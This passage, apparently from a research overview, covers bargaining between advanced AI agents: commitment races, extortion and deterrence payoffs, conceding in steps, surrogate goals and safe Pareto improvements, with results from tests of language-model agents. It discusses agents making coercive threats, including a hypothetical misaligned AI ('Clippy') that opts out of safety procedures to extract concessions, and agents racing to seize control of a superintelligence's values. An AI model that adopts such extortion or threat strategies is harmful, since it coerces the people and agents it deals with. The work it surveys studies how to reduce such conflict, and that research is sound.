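Greater intelligence may not help much either. As a Go program improves, it finds humans easier to beat but not copies of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at finding ways to take a larger share. They may well cooperate in practice, but only if their skill at cooperating grows faster than their skill at taking more.

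*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, argued more optimistically that agents could easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The revised claim was only that the proposal might keep a slight overlap in demands from causing a disaster if both sides race.

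### Whether refusals or demands are likelier to prevail

The best reason to expect that refusal will win is that targets can cooperate. A target who shares her decision procedure with many others chooses for all of them, and together they may make threats unprofitable. In the extortion game, making demands stops being worthwhile once more than 60% of targets refuse.

But committers may share a decision procedure too. Suppose some of them are immovable, meaning they always make the demand and punish refusal, while the others threaten only targets who will pay. A target who always pays loses 3 every time, and one who always refuses loses 13 whenever she meets an immovable committer. She does better to pay once immovable committers make up more than 3/13 of all committers, or about 23%. With these payoffs, immovable committers need to make up a smaller share of their own population than refusers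 do.

This comparison depends on the payoffs. In the earlier notation, refusers need a share of $g/(g+c)$ to make threats unprofitable, and immovable committers need a share of $D/H$ to make refusal unprofitable. The first share is small when carrying out the threat would hurt the committer badly, and the second is small when the harm to the target is large compared with the demand. Both are true of a nuclear threat. If war would be 99 times as bad for the committer as winning would be good, and 100 times as bad for the target as giving way, either group needs to be only slightly more than 1% of its population. Both sides could then reasonably believe that enough others were like them for their policy to work.

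DiGiovanni adds that evolution tends to favour a preference for equal treatment, which also makes fair demands safer than greedy ones. Kokotajlo expects bullies to waste resources fighting agents that have learned or evolved defences, and perhaps to face an alliance of their victims. According to Soto, an agent that stakes everything on its opponents giving in will sometimes be wrong and may not survive, while one that always adjusts to them avoids fights but may lose most of what it has to bullies. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

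These considerations favour moderate demands more clearly than they favour refusal. They are less reassuring when each side already thinks its own demand is moderate, as both governments might have over Berlin.

Since it is so uncertain who will prevail, some researchers have looked for ways to make a clash less harmful without deciding who is right. *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* notes that every threat carried out has both a threatener and a target. It concludes that, if we know nothing else about the agents, changing how an agent makes threats is about as valuable as changing how it responds to them.

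### Conceding in steps

Yudkowsky proposed that each side start with the outcome it considers fair, then offer a list of concessions, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In an example DiGiovanni quotes, the payoffs start at 100 each, then fall to 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The two sides settle when their lists meet, and fight only if the lists never meet.

Return to the two programs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, who get 8 each if they always defect. One thinks that 12 each is fair, and the other thinks that 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. Their lists might be:

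| Step | First program offers | Second program offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 12 | 11, 13 |
| 2 | 11, 11.5 | 10.5, 12 |
| 3 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 |

They settle at 10 and 11, which wastes some of what they could have earned but is better for both than fighting. The second program gains nothing by making the first concede, because it would have got 12 by accepting the first offer.

DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure has good incentives once both sides have agreed to use it, but he thinks one of them may refuse. He imagines two AIs, Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the procedure, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. If the procedure makes conflict less harmful, Friendly may risk demanding more, so Clippy opts out.

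The payoffs in Chicken show how this could happen. A crash gives each driver −10, and a driver should swerve if she thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the other will go straight. Suppose Friendly puts this chance at 30%. It swerves, and Clippy goes straight and gets 1. Now suppose a procedure changes the crash payoff to −2. Going straight gives Friendly $(1-p)-2p = 1-3p$ on average, and swerving still gives it $-p$, so it should go straight whenever $p$ is below one half. At 30% it now goes straight. If Clippy also goes straight, Clippy gets −2 instead of 1.

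Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy doesn't. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy hadn't taken part, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

### Surrogate goals

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained originally. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The parties do not have to agree on what is fair, because the change is meant to keep each side's chance of getting its way and reduce the damage when they clash.

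The simplest example is a *surrogate goal*, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. Someone who hands decisions to an agent gives it an extra goal, so that other people can threaten that goal instead of something that matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent bargains for him. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would not harm Bob.

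Suppose, for example, that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and gain Alice $200, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and that his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time.

| Alice threatens to | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on advertisements | $580 | $80 |
| Burn $100 | $180 | $80 |
| Burn $90 | $180 | $84 |

Burning $100 costs Alice the same as paying for the advertisements, so she has no reason to prefer it. Bob can give her a reason by making his agent respond to her burning $90 as it would to her spending $100 on advertisements. This saves him $400 on average, without anyone having to decide whether Alice's demand was extortion.

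For a surrogate goal to work, the agent must not act on its knowledge that burning money is harmless. If it refused threats to burn money more often, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. But Bob would like his agent always to refuse, since refusing would no longer hurt him. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals may therefore work only if people adopt them before deciding how to bargain.

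Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same. The model had to choose whether to give in. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught a model to answer a surrogate threat as it had answered the ordinary one. These experiments used GPT-3.5, by now an old model.
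- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate context, so that at the last step the model did not know that the original threat was harmless.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the model's ordinary responses about equally well, and both did far better than the prompt alone. The researchers also tested for side effects, using pointless threats that affected neither goal and situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat. The second test matters because an agent that made special efforts to save Alice's money in ordinary life would be a nuisance to Bob. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong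 undesirable ones for some models and tests.

These experiments tested only how the target responds. Bob also needs Alice to notice his agent's new goal, believe it is real and change her threat. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk announced plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It said current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, based on its informal experience.

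### Renegotiating after a clash

A second kind of safe Pareto improvement changes what happens if the demands conflict, but not the demands themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through computer programs. Each program acts as it otherwise would, but if the result would be wasteful and the other program is also written to switch, both switch to an outcome that is better for everyone.

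The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50% say in those values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They can add a clause under which, if their demands clash, both try to seize control without using the device. The clause leaves their demands unchanged, and the struggle is still dangerous, but it is better for both than certain destruction. They could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

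Agents may still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each will prefer to take part in an arrangement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded. The arrangement does not reward greed, because the fallback is no better for an agent than conceding everything. One assumption is that agents who opt out will not bargain harder against those who take part. Another is that agents can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

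Other versions have the parties' representatives play a modified game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that representatives will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the parties first commit to turning each of a set of tokens into a real outcome, and their representatives then play a game whose results are only those tokens. The parties can also agree to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that their methods did substantially better than earlier ones in experiments.

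Oesterheld has pointed out that the reasoning behind some of these proposals shows only that a change is better than the parties' usual way of bargaining, not that they should adopt it rather than some third option. For example, Bob would be better off with a surrogate goal than with his old policy, but he might do better still by refusing every threat.

### How these devices affect deterrence

None of these devices distinguishes extortion from deterrence, so each reduces the damage from both. Conceding in steps can seriously weaken a deterrent. In the deterrence game, a would-be thief gains 3 if she goes unpunished and loses 10 if she is punished, so the owner can deter her by making punishment more than 23% likely. If a clash instead led to a compromise in which she lost only 1, she would steal unless she thought the chance of a clash was above 75%.

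A surrogate goal preserves more of the deterrent. If the thief's agent fears having the owner's money burned as much as prison, it steals no more often than before. But a surrogate punishment can only deter. It would not keep a thief locked up, and a bank would not agree to burn money instead of foreclosing, because it needs the house to recover its loan. Other potential thieves might also be less afraid if they saw that the thief had suffered nothing, unless their own agents had the same surrogate goal.

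A surrogate goal would have helped the Soviets much more than the Americans in the standoff over Berlin. Carrying out the substitute threat has to be nearly as bad for the side making it as carrying out the original, or that side will have a reason to make more threats. Instead of threatening to launch missiles, the Americans would have had to threaten to inflict a loss on themselves almost as bad as nuclear war. If deterrence then failed, carrying out the threat would have ruined the United States and left the Soviet Union unharmed.

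Renegotiation could have spared both countries a nuclear war by giving them a fallback that left each no worse off than if it had conceded. That fallback might have been to make West Berlin useless to both. The Americans would have lost the city and the Soviets would not have gained it. This would have been hard on the Berliners, but far better than nuclear war. However, if the Soviets could have counted on this fallback, they would have had little to lose by trying to take the city.

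The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its opponent had not agreed to the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, which is stricter, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the opponent would not agree. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent agrees meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded 50% knowing it could not count on a fallback. If the Soviets had met the second condition, they would have left West Berlin alone whenever the prospect of real retaliation would have stopped them, but the Americans would have had no way to check that they met it.
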